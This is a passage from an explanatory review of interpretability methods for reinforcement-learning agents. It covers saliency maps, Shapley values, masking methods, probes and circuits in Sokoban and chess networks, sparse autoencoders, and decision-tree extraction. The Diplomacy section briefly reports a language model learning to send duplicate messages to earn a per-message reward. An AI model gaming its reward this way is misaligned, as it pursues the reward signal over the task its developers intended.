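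To make such claims testable, Atrey and colleagues recommend stating them in a fixed form:

*X* is salient ⇒ the agent has learned *R*, resulting in behaviour *B*

In the Breakout story, *X* is the bricks, *R* is the ability to identify a partly finished tunnel, and *B* is moving the paddle to send the ball there. The researcher then changes the game state while preserving the concept, for example by moving the tunnel, and checks whether the saliency moves with it. The change should alter as little else as possible. Moving the player in Amidar, for instance, would also change the player's distance to every enemy.

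This form would have helped with the Pong agents, whose heat maps looked right, because it requires the researcher to say what the agent uses the opponent's paddle for.

Beylier and colleagues have since tried to make the maps less open to interpretation. They add up the saliency of all the pixels that belong to an object, average the totals over 50 fixed screens, and track the averages through training. Because the screens stay the same, any change must come from the network's weights, not from an object's size or sharp edges. They also repeat the measurement with other saliency methods and compare the results with the policy's behaviour, for example after recolouring parts of Breakout. They warn that the totals alone cannot establish that a policy uses an object. The researchers also have to choose and label the objects in advance, so the totals leave out any cue they did not think of.

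Beylier and colleagues also describe earlier work in which agents' saliency maps became more like human gaze as training went on and scores improved. This resemblance makes the maps more plausible, but the Pong maps were also plausible.

### Dividing a team's reward

Credit can be assigned to agents instead of pixels. The separate values that VDN learns are a poor measure of each agent's contribution, because training constrains only their sum. Game theory offers a stricter way to divide credit for a result among the agents.

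Suppose robot A earns 4 points alone and robot B earns 2, but together they earn 10. Four of the ten points come from cooperation, so the solo scores do not show how to divide the total. Lloyd Shapley's solution, published in 1953, is to have the robots join the team one at a time, record how much each adds when it joins, and average each robot's additions over every possible order.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds |
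|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 4 | 6 |
| B, then A | 8 | 2 |
| Average | 6 | 4 |

A's Shapley value is 6 and B's is 4. For any number of agents n, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here S is any coalition of agents that does not include agent i, and v(S) is what that coalition earns. The sum runs over all such coalitions. The fraction is the share of orders in which the agents could join where exactly the members of S come before i.

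*Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the Shapley value as the only method that meets four conditions. Under these conditions, the shares add up to the team's total, agents with the same effect get the same share, an agent that never changes anything gets zero, and the shares for two games add up when the games are combined. Because no other method meets all four, nobody can move two points from A to B, whereas VDN's values allow this.

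Removing each agent once from the full team and recording the loss is simpler than computing Shapley values, but it can mislead. If two robots can each press a button worth 10 points and one press is enough, removing either robot doesn't change the score, so both look useless, whereas the Shapley value gives each robot 5 points.

The drawback is the amount of computation. Each agent is either in a coalition or out of it, so every added agent doubles the number of coalitions. Ten agents form 1,024 coalitions, counting the empty one, and twenty form more than a million. Because most games involve chance, each coalition must play many episodes. At 1,000 episodes per coalition, a team of ten needs about a million episodes and a team of twenty about a billion. The same difficulty arises when the "players" are a single agent's inputs. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*,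 Beechey and Şimşek (2025) call the amount of computation an obstacle to using Shapley explanations and propose a learned approximation.

### Removing an agent from a running game

To find out how much reward agent A earns without agent B, a researcher has to decide how B behaves, because B is usually still in the game. B can stand still, move at random or copy the actions of another trained agent. In Weinberg's *MACIE* (2025), agents treated as absent follow a baseline policy, which can represent average behaviour.

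Suppose the figures in the example came from games in which the absent robot stood still. If the absent B moves at random instead, it keeps bumping into A, and A earns only 1. With everything else unchanged, A's value falls to (1 + 8) / 2 = 4.5 and B's rises to (9 + 2) / 2 = 5.5. B now appears to be the more valuable robot, though neither policy has changed, because the new calculation compares B with a robot that moves at random rather than one that stands still.

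*Collective eXplainable AI* (Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2021) reports an early test of Shapley values on trained teams. To estimate an agent's Shapley value without playing out every coalition thoroughly, the researchers repeatedly drew a coalition at random, played one episode with the agent and one without it, and averaged the differences over 1,000 such pairs. With five agents, this took about ten hours on a six-core desktop processor.

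In their first game, three predators trained with MADDPG chased a prey. The predators' Shapley values followed the number of times each one caught the prey, whether their speeds were equal or different. With equal speeds, the sampled values were within 5 per cent of the exact ones on average. These results are reassuring, but a predator that drives the prey towards a teammate contributes without catching anything, and counting catches cannot show whether its share of the credit is right.

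The second game, Harvest, was a better test because the experiment could have contradicted the Shapley values. Six agents collect apples, which stop growing back if the agents strip a tree bare. Five agents had similar Shapley values, while the value for the sixth, Agent 5, was close to zero. In recordings, Agent 5 wandered without picking apples. When the researchers removed it from the map, the team's reward stayed at about 450, as expected from Agent 5's Shapley value.

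The choice of substitute also affected the values in Harvest. Values calculated with idle substitutes differed by an average of 73.1 points from those calculated with substitutes that copied a teammate. If the five useful agents divided 450 points equally, each would get 90, so the choice of substitute can change most of an agent's share. Random and copying substitutes gave more similar results, with an average difference of 20.5 points. The agents' values relative to one another stayed broadly consistent across the three methods.

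Heuillet and colleagues prefer idle substitutes because moving ones can strip trees and run into the edge of the map. But doing nothing is not neutral in every task, since a car that stops on a motorway is more dangerous than one that keeps up with the traffic.

They also stress that the values are averages over many episodes and cannot explain one episode or one action. Even an exact Shapley value describes only what an agent's presence is worth to the team, not what drives its decisions, which an explanation must get right to be faithful to the policy.

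### Which agent matters at each moment

*Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates each agent's importance at every time step. It defines importance as the change in the team's reward if that agent acted at random. These estimates can show which footballer mattered just before a goal, which an average over whole games cannot.

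Testing every combination of agents and moments would take too long, so EMAI trains a second set of networks, called masking agents, while the original policies stay fixed. Each masking agent decides at every step whether to replace one team member's action with a random one. The masking agents get a bonus for each action they randomise and a penalty if the team's total reward moves away from its usual level. They therefore learn to randomise actions that make little difference, and an agent whose actions they usually leave alone counts as important. The method needs no access to the original networks' weights.

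To check the rankings, the researchers randomised the actions of the top-ranked agent at each step over 500 episodes. They divided the resulting change in reward by the change they got when they picked the agent blindly:

relative change = |R(top-ranked) − R(original)| / |R(blind pick) − R(original)|

A value of 1 means that the ranking is no better than a random one. The researchers also ran two practical tests. In one, they added noise to the top-ranked agent's observations and measured how much reward the team lost. In the other, they "patched" that agent by replacing its action with one recorded in a similar situation during a successful episode, and measured how much reward the team gained. For four of the seven tasks, the table lists EMAI's result, then the best result among three competing methods.

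| Task | Relative change | Reward lost to noise | Reward gained by patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 8 marines | 1.86 / 1.49 | 1.43 / 0.53 | 0.92 / 0.71 |
| StarCraft, 27 marines against 30 | 1.60 / 1.12 | 1.41 / 0.48 | 1.11 / 0.90 |
| Football, three attackers against one defender and a goalkeeper | 1.22 / 1.10 | 2.30 / 1.89 | 0.33 / 0.03 |
| Cooperative navigation | 2.83 / 2.39 | 23.57 / 18.14 | 12.57 / 10.56 |

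The relative-change test favours EMAI because it randomises actions, and EMAI was trained with the same operation. The noise and patching tests interfere with the agents in other ways, and EMAI came first on both in all seven tasks. Those results are better evidence that EMAI finds agents whose actions matter, although some gains are small compared with the spread of the results. The football gain of 0.33, for example, has a standard deviation of 0.41.

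Chen and colleagues also asked 36 people to watch replays in which each method had marked the critical agents. Three quarters found EMAI's choices closer to their intuition, and 58 per cent thought it helped to identify flaws in the team's strategy. These answers measure how plausible the choices seemed to viewers. In the battle of 27 marines against 30, EMAI marked units on the flanks, which the researchers interpret as the key to surrounding a larger enemy. The marks show that those units mattered, but the strategy is the researchers' interpretation, like the story about tunnels in Breakout, and would need a separate test.

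EMAI may misjudge the importance of interchangeable agents. In the example of two robots and one button, the masking agents could do best by randomising one robot's actions and leaving the other's unchanged. One robot would then look important and the other unimportant, although they do the same job.

*MAGIC-MASK* (Maliha and Hougen, 2025) builds similar masks into training, so the method also shapes the policies it explains. Each agent has a mask network that outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the agent acts at random when the number is 0.5 or lower. The agents regularly share the states they have tested this way, so that the others can concentrate on different ones. In Pong, each agent plays its own copy of the game, so "multi-agent" there means that several learners pool what they find, not that they affect one another's games.

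One of the paper's main measures is "fidelity between agents", which is how similarly the agents behave when they share masks. MAGIC-MASK scores 0.92 on this measure in Pong, compared with 0.78 for StateMask, an earlier single-agent method. A high score does not establish that an explanation is faithful, because agents can agree with one another while the explanation of their behaviour is wrong.

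As a second measure, Maliha and Hougen randomised actions at the steps that each method had marked as critical. In Pong, reward fell by 15.1 per cent with MAGIC-MASK and 12.4 per cent with StateMask. They say that a larger fall indicates a better explanation, but then credit MAGIC-MASK with the smallest fall, which contradicts their figures. Even if a larger fall is better, the comparison is hard to interpret because each method trained its own agents, and a larger fall may come from a more fragile policy.

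There are also reasons to be cautious about other figures in the paper. It reports an average reward of 22.5 for Pong, although the highest possible score under the ordinary rules is 21. The four competing methods have exactly the same values for the shift in the policy after masking in games as different as Connect 4 and highway driving. The paper has no user study, so it does not establish plausibility either.

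### Sixteen numbers without names

Shapley values can also divide one policy's decision among its inputs. With 28,224 pixels, there are far too many coalitions to evaluate, and a single pixel's share would mean little. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026), a single-agent method, therefore uses a convolutional network to compress the frames into 16 numbers, then calculates a share for each. It treats a number as missing by averaging the policy's output over situations that match the remaining numbers. This avoids the impossible inputs that a blurred patch creates.

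The researchers also record 1,000 episodes of play and fit simple models, including decision trees, that predict the agent's action from the 16 numbers. In Ms. Pac-Man, the trees scored almost exactly the same as the PPO and DQN agents they imitated. In both Atari games, the agents trained with A2C took the same action at every step, so imitating them was not a meaningful test. The researchers fit the trees without using the Shapley values, so the trees' scores do not show whether the Shapley values are correct.

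A model that matches an agent's actions more often does not necessarily perform better. In LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, a tree chose the same action as a DQN agent in 78 per cent of situations but earned only 45.6 per cent of the agent's return. Logistic regression, a model based on weighted sums, agreed with the agent in only 73 per cent but earned almost twice the agent's return.

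The trees for the Atari games are easy to follow, but their features have no clear meaning. In one example from Ms. Pac-Man, the agent takes action 7 because feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is below 1.97 and feature 11 is below 20.08. A person can check each condition without learning whether feature 13 has anything to do with a ghost. Qian and colleagues list this as a limitation. They also had a language model put the decisions into words, but the result mostly restates the thresholds. The paper reports scores for the full trees but prints only three levels of each, so readers do not see the whole policy.

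LunarLander's inputs are already named quantities, such as the lander's vertical speed. Vertical speed had the largest share of credit for all three agents, and someone could test this claim by changing the speed.

In a study of the Ms. Pac-Man tree, fifty people worked out which action it would choose in four situations and then rated how much they trusted it. The first task tests whether people can follow the tree and the second tests plausibility, but neither tests faithfulness to the original network. The questions also appear to belong to a different tree from the one in *ReShap*'s worked example. They give values in the thousands for features 2, 4 and 12, which don't fit the thresholds in that example but do fit those in an earlier paper, Qian and Zhao's *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2026).

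An importance score doesn't show how an input would have to change for the agent to act differently. Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, search for that change directly. Starting from one situation, their program changes one variable at a time, checks which action the policy chooses, and moves further from the starting point until the action changes. Because the program tests the policy itself, errors in a stand-in model can't affect the results.

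Elashkin and Grumberg tried this on a simulated taxi that has to collect a passenger. When the fully trained taxi was at the passenger's location, it picked the passenger up in only three connected situations, which differed only in the destination. Moving the taxi or the passenger by one step changed the action. In another situation, the taxi had to drive south to reach the passenger, and it chose the same action across 125 connected situations. A half-trained taxi drove the wrong way there, and any single change altered its decision. The method works well because the taxi's position, the passenger's location and the destination are separate variables with few possible values. Elashkin and Grumberg note that if the variables are raw pixels, the smallest change that alters the action may mean little to a person.

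## Reading the computation inside a trained policy

The methods in the previous section change a policy's inputs, or the agents that play alongside it, and measure its outputs. Mechanistic interpretability examines the computation in between, through the network's weights, which stay fixed after training, and its activations, which are the numbers its units output for a particular input.

| Tool | Question | What a positive result establishes |
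|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Can a weighted sum of the activations predict a named quantity? | The information is present |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change the behaviour as expected? | The policy uses the information, or something close to it |
| Circuit | Which weights compute the quantity and pass it on? | How the policy gets from input to action |
| Sparse autoencoder | Which directions recur in the activations? | Candidates for quantities that nobody named in advance |

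Circuits provide the strongest evidence, followed by interventions and then probes. Sparse autoencoders only propose candidate features, which researchers then have to test with other methods.

### Decoding and use

To train a probe, a researcher records a layer's activations *h* over many episodes, notes the right answer for each, and fits one set of weights per possible answer:

score of answer k = wₖ · h + cₖ

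The policy itself does not change. In the earlier Pong example, one unit output *b* + *p*, the sum of the ball's and paddle's heights, and another output *b* − *p* + 1. Suppose the next layer uses only the second unit and moves the paddle up whenever that unit's output is above 1. A probe can still read the sum of the heights perfectly from the first unit, but changing that unit's output would not change any move.

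Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018), in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, probed robots trained with MADDPG on cooperative navigation. At each of the 25 time steps, they tried to predict from one robot's hidden units which target each teammate would end up covering. Probes on the first hidden layer were right 50 to 70 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing, and they beat chance even at the first step. They were also more accurate than probes on the robot's observations. The hidden layer gets all its information from those observations, so the network must have converted that information into a form that makes the target easier to predict with a weighted sum.

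Probes on the ordinary version of the robots had scored even higher, because each robot tended to cover the same target in every episode. In one training run, the third robot covered the third target in 99 per cent of the successful episodes, so a probe could be right almost every time by always giving the same answer. To prevent this, the researchers shuffled the order of the robots in each training episode.

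The robots' favourite targets also made them poor partners. When two scripted robots each went straight to a fixed target, the third robot completed the team's task in 78 per cent of episodes if its favourite was free, but in only 5 or 2 per cent if another target was free, depending on which one.

Matiisen and colleagues did not change the hidden units and watch what the robots did, so their probes do not show that a robot acts on what it could know about its teammates. The simplest intervention of this kind adds a probe's own weights to the activations:

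h′ = h + wₖ

If the robot uses the information, pushing its activations towards "my teammate is going to target 2" should make it go elsewhere. But adding any large vector disturbs a network, so the researcher also needs to try random vectors of the same size.

### A plan inside a Sokoban player

In Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a walled 8 × 8 grid. The player cannot pull, so a box pushed into the wrong corner makes the level unsolvable. Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), an agent that plays the game well, has no built-in simulator for trying out moves, yet it solves more levels if it has to wait a few steps before acting. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for a plan in DRC's activations.

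Their agent receives the board as symbols and has three layers. Each layer has a memory with 32 numbers for every square. Before each move, the agent runs through all three layers three times, and each run is called a tick. The researchers trained probes to predict two things about every square:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, or "never";
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, or "never".

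The correct answers depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could fill them in only after each episode ended. The smallest probes used only the 32 numbers at the square in question and had 160 weights each, 32 for each of the five possible answers. The researchers trained them on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000. Because "never" is correct for most squares, they used the macro F1 score, which counts the five answers equally, so a probe that always outputs "never" scores poorly.

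These probes far outperformed probes on the raw board for both questions and in all three layers. Adding the numbers from the eight neighbouring squares barely helped, so the agent seems to store each square's part of the plan at that square.

When the probes' predictions are drawn as arrows on the board, they mostly form connected routes from boxes to targets, occasionally with an arrow missing. The researchers then forced the agent to stand still for its first five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the decoded plan predicted the agent's later moves increasingly well. In individual levels, routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, and a route that ran into an obstacle was replaced by another.

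To test whether the agent follows this plan, Bush and colleagues designed 400 levels, each with a short route and a long one. The routes were for the agent itself in 200 levels and for a box in the other 200. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. They added the vector for "never" along the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

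| Layer changed | Agent's path: probe vectors | Agent's path: random vectors | Box's path: probe vectors | Box's path: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors were a necessary comparison because they sent the agent the long way round in about three out of ten levels of the first kind, though results varied widely from one random vector to the next. The probes' vectors still did much better, most clearly in the third layer, so the agent uses the decoded plan or something close to it. The weakest result is for box routes in the first layer, where the gap is only 25 percentage points.

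### The weights that build the plan

The interventions show that the plan matters but not how the agent arrives at it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes circuits as filling this gap because they show how components act on one another across layers, whereas features describe activations in isolation.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced a large part of such a circuit in a different DRC agent, trained for two billion steps. Its input is a colour picture with one pixel per square. Its memory has 96 channels, 32 in each layer, and each channel is a grid with one number per square. The researchers inspected every channel by hand and found that they could read the plan without probes. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high number at a square means that the agent will push a box to the right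 from there.

| Type of channel | Number | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | where the agent will push a box in a given direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | where the agent will move in a given direction |
| Combined paths | 29 | several directions mixed together |
| Next action | 8 | the very next move |
| Objects | 8 | mainly the positions of targets |
| No label | 21 | no pattern that the researchers could identify |

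Taufeeque and colleagues call the 59 channels for box movement, agent movement and combined paths "path channels". When they erased what these channels carried over from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3 per cent, so the larger number of path channels does not fully explain the difference.

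The plan grows through kernels, small grids of weights that a layer applies at every square, like the filters in the Atari network. Imagine a corridor with a box on square 1 and a target on square 5. The agent has to push right from squares 1, 2, 3 and 4. Some kernels respond to the box and raise the "box right" value at square 1. Others respond to the target and raise it at square 4. Extension kernels then spread these values along the corridor. Leaving out most of the detail, the update is:

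new R(x) = R(x) + α·R(x − 1) + β·R(x + 1) + signals from boxes, targets and walls

R(x) is the "box right" value at square x, and α and β are positive weights. The α term extends the route forwards from square 1 to square 2, and the β term extends it backwards from square 4 to square 3, so the two halves now meet.

Other kernels copy a value from one direction's channel to another's, which lets a route turn. Their weights are smaller, so routes run straight until something blocks them. Walls produce negative values, and the extension kernels pass these back along the route and erase it, so an alternative can form. If two directions compete at the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

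To test this account of backtracking, the researchers made the negative values at obstacles positive. The neighbouring part of the route then remained in 85.1 per cent of cases in the channels for moves more than about ten steps ahead, but in only 48.9 per cent in the channels for nearer moves. The researchers attribute the lower figure to negative values serving other functions in those channels.

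Reading the weights also showed that the agent usually takes the shortest route because the two halves of a short route meet sooner. An observer who knew only the agent's behavior and its reward, which subtracts 0.1 for every step, would conclude that it compares lengths, but the path channels do not record length. When the researchers started the agent with two partly built routes that each needed two more squares, it chose the one of length 13 over the one of length 7.

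They could repair a fault as well. On boards much larger than those used in training, the values faded before the two ends of a long route could meet. Multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 let the network solve one such level at up to 40 × 40 squares, whereas it had previously failed at 30 × 30. (The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but its appendix reports that 1.4 can leave the plan stuck in a loop.)

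Taufeeque and colleagues also compared editing the channels directly with editing them using probes. In 10,000 situations, they tried to change the action the agent was about to take. Direct edits to the box-movement channels worked in 86.3 per cent of cases, compared with 82.5 per cent for probes. For the agent's own movement, the figures were 53.2 and 20.7 per cent. They attribute the difference to the probes also putting weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan. A channel can improve a probe's predictions even if the agent doesn't act on it.

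### How much of the network this explains

The researchers could label 75 of the 96 channels, and the remaining 21 seem to matter little. The labels are only rough descriptions. When the researchers tried to reproduce each channel from the positions of objects and the agent's future moves, the correlation with the real values was 0.66 for box-movement channels, 0.51 for agent-movement channels and 0.40 for unlabelled channels. They regard these figures as lower bounds because the model they used to reproduce the channels was so simple. They also cannot explain some of the agent's behaviour. It sometimes pushes one box part of the way, switches to another and then returns to the first, and a slight change to an obstacle can alter its plan for no apparent reason.

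Judging by its layer sizes, the network has about 1.2 million weights, which makes it somewhat smaller than the 2015 Atari network. About 0.8 million of these weights are in the part that turns the final memory into an action. Taufeeque and colleagues consider their account the most detailed available for a network of this complexity.

These results come from one type of agent in a small grid puzzle. Four more DRC networks, trained from different random starting points, developed similar channels and kernels, so the result does not depend on a single training run. But DRC's design makes it much easier to interpret, because it keeps the layout of the board throughout its memory. Every number therefore belongs to a particular square, unlike in the Atari network's largest layer.

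Similar tools have explained only parts of VPT, the Minecraft agent, which is about 200 times as large. Jucys and colleagues studied how it completes a three-to-ten-minute task with a memory of 6.4 seconds. They found that it draws mostly on the last three or four frames and on a few older ones, such as those showing the notice that appears after it makes a stone pickaxe. It may use the older frames to identify which stage of the task it has reached, but the researchers call this idea speculative.

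*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) reports that most successful explanations in the wider field of mechanistic interpretability come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, and that the mechanisms behind agents' failures in realistic environments remain largely unknown.

### Chess networks trained by self-play

Unlike DRC, which learns alone, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) was the earliest prominent study of a policy trained against another player. It used linear probes to look for concepts that human players use, from specific patterns on the board to the quantities that Stockfish, a conventional chess program, uses to evaluate a position. The researchers probed every layer at many points in training. The journal version uses "what–when–where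 plots" to show when in training each concept becomes decodable and in which layer. Many human concepts were at least partly decodable.

Probes can find only the concepts on the list. A follow-up, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), therefore searched AlphaZero's activations for concepts absent from human games. It kept those that another AI agent could learn, then had four of the world's top grandmasters study positions that illustrated them. This tests whether people can learn from the network, but it doesn't explain why the network chose a given move.

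Even a successful intervention can leave a decision unexplained, as work on Leela Chess Zero, an open program trained in the same way as AlphaZero, shows. Researchers had already found that its network represents future moves and uses them to choose the current one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined how that choice develops over 15 layers. They fed the activations after each layer straight into the part of the network that selects a move, to see what it would play if it stopped there. In many chess puzzles, a middle layer favoured the winning move but the full network played a different one.

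The researchers collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, keeping only those that are hard to solve without looking ahead. The network solved 23,601 puzzles that met the same criteria. In the forgotten puzzles, probes could still decode the future moves of the correct line, and interfering with the squares involved still lowered the probability of the correct move. The look-ahead still worked, but something later in the network outweighed it.

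Most of these solutions (87.3 per cent) involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. In 97 per cent of cases, its estimate of the winning chances favoured the correct move. When the researchers pushed the activations away from safe play, the network found the solution in 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. An explanation that described only the look-ahead would therefore predict the wrong move, even though the look-ahead is a real computation. These results apply to the network alone, whereas in matches Leela combines it with a search through possible continuations.

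### Finding directions without naming them first

A person can inspect 96 channels one by one, but not the many thousands of units in a large network. Single units also often mix several quantities, as in the Pong example. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) attributes this mixing to a policy representing far more quantities than a layer has units.

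A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a second, small network that rewrites a layer's activations *x* as a much longer list of numbers *z*, called features, and then reconstructs *x* from that list:

z = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Dz

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ · (sum of the features)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first part of the loss penalizes reconstruction error, and the second keeps most features at zero. Suppose two units represent three quantities as the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The activation (−1, 1.74) involves both units, but it is twice the second direction, so the autoencoder can describe it with one feature of strength 2.

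The features come without names, so a person or a language model has to look at the situations in which each one is active and suggest a label. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the method to the activations of a game-playing agent and checks the resulting features against concepts such as which shape the agent selected. It measures the match by precision, where 0.9 means that the concept holds in 90% of the decisions for which the feature is active. As with a probe, high precision does not establish that the agent uses the feature.

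### Language models that learn to play Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a major power, negotiate with one another and compete for territory. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied two training runs in which a large language model, Qwen3-235B, learned the game in natural language. Each run had 3,200 games, and the model improved in only one run.

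The researchers applied a ready-made sparse autoencoder with 262,000 features to the activations of Gemma 3 as it read the transcripts, not to those of Qwen3, the model that was learning. The features therefore act as very detailed tags for the text. They describe what the players wrote and did, but not how Qwen3 chose it. The researchers also had a language model group related features. Separately, other language models summarised the games and suggested how behaviour had changed during training.

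The summaries picked up broad developments, such as alliances against Germany and fewer mistakes with the game's tools, while the features picked up details of style. During training, the model increasingly adopted a Napoleonic persona with royal titles and more often corrected itself in the middle of its reasoning.

One discovery was that the model began to write duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. It also learned to send duplicate messages, but this was predictable because the reward included 0.02 points for each message sent in the game's movement phases. Another feature tracked correct use of the command that ends a phase. It distinguished the unsuccessful run from the other run at the sixth batch of training, three batches before their rewards diverged. A simple count of that command might have shown the same difference, but someone would have had to think of counting it.

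To test whether such findings are useful, the researchers first asked three developers of the Diplomacy environment to rate them. They then gave a language model two short excerpts, one from early in training and one from late, and checked whether a finding helped it tell which was which. Finally, 32 volunteers tried nearly the same task.

| Source of the finding | Rated helpful (0 to 1) | Rated easy to apply (0 to 1) | Significantly helped the language model | Raised people's accuracy |
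|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written summaries | 0.90 | 0.86 | 3 of 14 | 1 of 6 |
| Groups of features | 0.85 | 0.83 | 26 of 29 | 7 of 12 |
| Single features | 0.63 | 0.72 | 9 of 20 | not tested |

The developers liked the summaries best, but these helped least in practice. Among the groups of features, knowing about the imperial role-play raised people's accuracy by 35 percentage points, while a finding about the use of foreign languages lowered it by 28, partly because several excerpts contained no foreign language. The test put the summaries at a disadvantage, since an excerpt of 250 tokens (roughly 200 words) cannot show a strategy that develops over a whole game. It was also small, with 277 responses spread over 18 findings, or about 15 each. Still, it shows that experts' approval is a poor guide to whether a finding will help people.

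Yan and colleagues also added ten of the findings to the instructions of an untrained model, and its average score rose from 38.20 to 43.65. They report a p-value of 0.006, which is consistent with 20 games per condition, but they describe only ten. With ten games, the same averages and spreads give a p-value just above 0.05.

### Readable text and pairs of networks

Agents that negotiate in words give an investigator far more to work with than a robot that outputs one of five moves. The investigator can search their messages, diaries and written reasoning for a pattern, as Yan and colleagues did with the duplicates. But the network also generates this text, and the reasons in it may be plausible without being faithful to the computation that produced the agent's actions. Some of that computation may never become text. For example, *ToM2Vec* (2026) trains an agent to represent what its partner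 is thinking as lists of numbers rather than words, so a transcript would not contain that part of its reasoning.

The effect of a message can also differ from what its wording suggests. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), pairs of small language models played ten rounds of simple games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Without communication, the models changed their action from one round to the next 63.8 per cent of the time. When each could send a one-sentence message before acting, the figure fell to 18.9 per cent. A reader of the transcripts would probably attribute this drop to the promises in the messages.

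To check, the researchers replayed the same decisions with different text in place of the partner's latest message and calculated the expected rate of switching. For Qwen 2.5, the partner's real message reduced this rate by 12.9 percentage points, and unrelated text reduced it by 7.4. For Falcon 3, the reductions were 4.4 and 4.8 points, so unrelated text reduced switching about as much as the real message did.

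Lorè and colleagues also intervened on the activations while games were in progress. They compared the average activations after messages about mutual benefit with those after self-interested messages, and took the difference as a direction *d*. Whenever a model chose an action, they removed that component:

h′ = h − (h · d)d

At one layer of Qwen 2.5, this raised the rate of switching in the Prisoner's Dilemma from 6 to 70 per cent. The researchers let each game continue from the altered actions, because a changed action changes what both players respond to in later rounds. The result is limited because they did not try removing random directions in these games, and because the two kinds of message differed in the action they favoured as well as in their wording. The players were also ready-made models following instructions, not policies that had learned together.

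As of December 2026, there appears to be no published circuit-level account of how two networks coordinate. Poupart and colleagues, who favour direct study of trained networks over interpretable designs, mention circuit discovery in multi-agent learning only as future work. For two robots, such an account would have to trace a signal through the first robot's weights to its move, from that move to the second robot's observation, and through the second robot's weights to its response. It would also have to cover many steps. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that explaining why an agent chose one action does not explain why a sequence of actions failed.

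## Replacing the network with decision trees

A circuit-level account is an attempt to describe how the network works while it still controls the agent. Another option is to use the network, called the expert, to train a decision tree, called the surrogate, which then controls the agent instead. The surrogate has to perform well and be small enough to follow.

### Learning a tree from a neural expert

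The obvious method is to record the expert's observations and actions and fit a tree to them. But the recordings contain only situations that the expert gets into. A small tree makes mistakes, which can lead to situations it has no examples of, where it makes more mistakes. For example, Chen, Milani and colleagues (2025), in *Making Teams and Influencing Agents*, tried this method on a simulation of seven junctions in the German city of Ingolstadt. The total queue length was 23.01 with the neural controllers and 169.43 with trees fitted to recordings of them.

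An earlier algorithm, DAgger, avoids this problem by letting the student act and recording what the expert would have done in the same situations. VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, designed for single agents, also takes into account how much each decision matters. It works as follows:

1. Run the current tree for several episodes and save every state it reaches. In the first round there is no tree yet, so the expert plays.
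2. Run the expert network on each saved state and record the action it chooses.
3. Add the new examples to those from earlier rounds and give every state a weight.
4. Draw a training set from this pool, picking states in proportion to their weights, and fit a new tree to it.
5. Repeat, then compare the trees from all the rounds and keep the best.

The weight of a state is the gap between the expert's best and worst action values:

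w(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

Suppose there are two possible actions. In one state their values are 10 and 9.9, so the weight is 0.1, and in another they are 10 and 2, so the weight is 8. The training algorithm draws the second state 80 times as often. If the tree has too few tests to get both states right, it will probably get the second one right, and its mistake in the first loses only 0.1 in value. Some experts were trained with policy gradients and have no action values, so VIPER uses the logarithms of their action probabilities instead. A state then gets a high weight if the expert is much more likely to take one action than another.

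Bastani and colleagues use a small example to show that a policy can agree with the expert more often than another policy and still score lower. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor. An exit near the left end is worth 30 points, and the right end is worth 29.5. The expert walks left and takes the exit. A policy that always moves left agrees with the expert at every step except the exit, which it walks past, so it scores nothing, while a policy that always moves right disagrees almost everywhere and scores 29.5.

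The weights also keep the trees smaller. In Pong, VIPER needed 127 nodes (tests and leaves together) to average 20 points, while DAgger needed 3,459. For a perfect score of 21, VIPER needed 769 and DAgger 7,967. Raising the average from 20 to 21 made VIPER's tree about six times as large. Smaller trees may still be possible, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER does not find the best trade-off between size and performance.

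### Finding and repairing a fault

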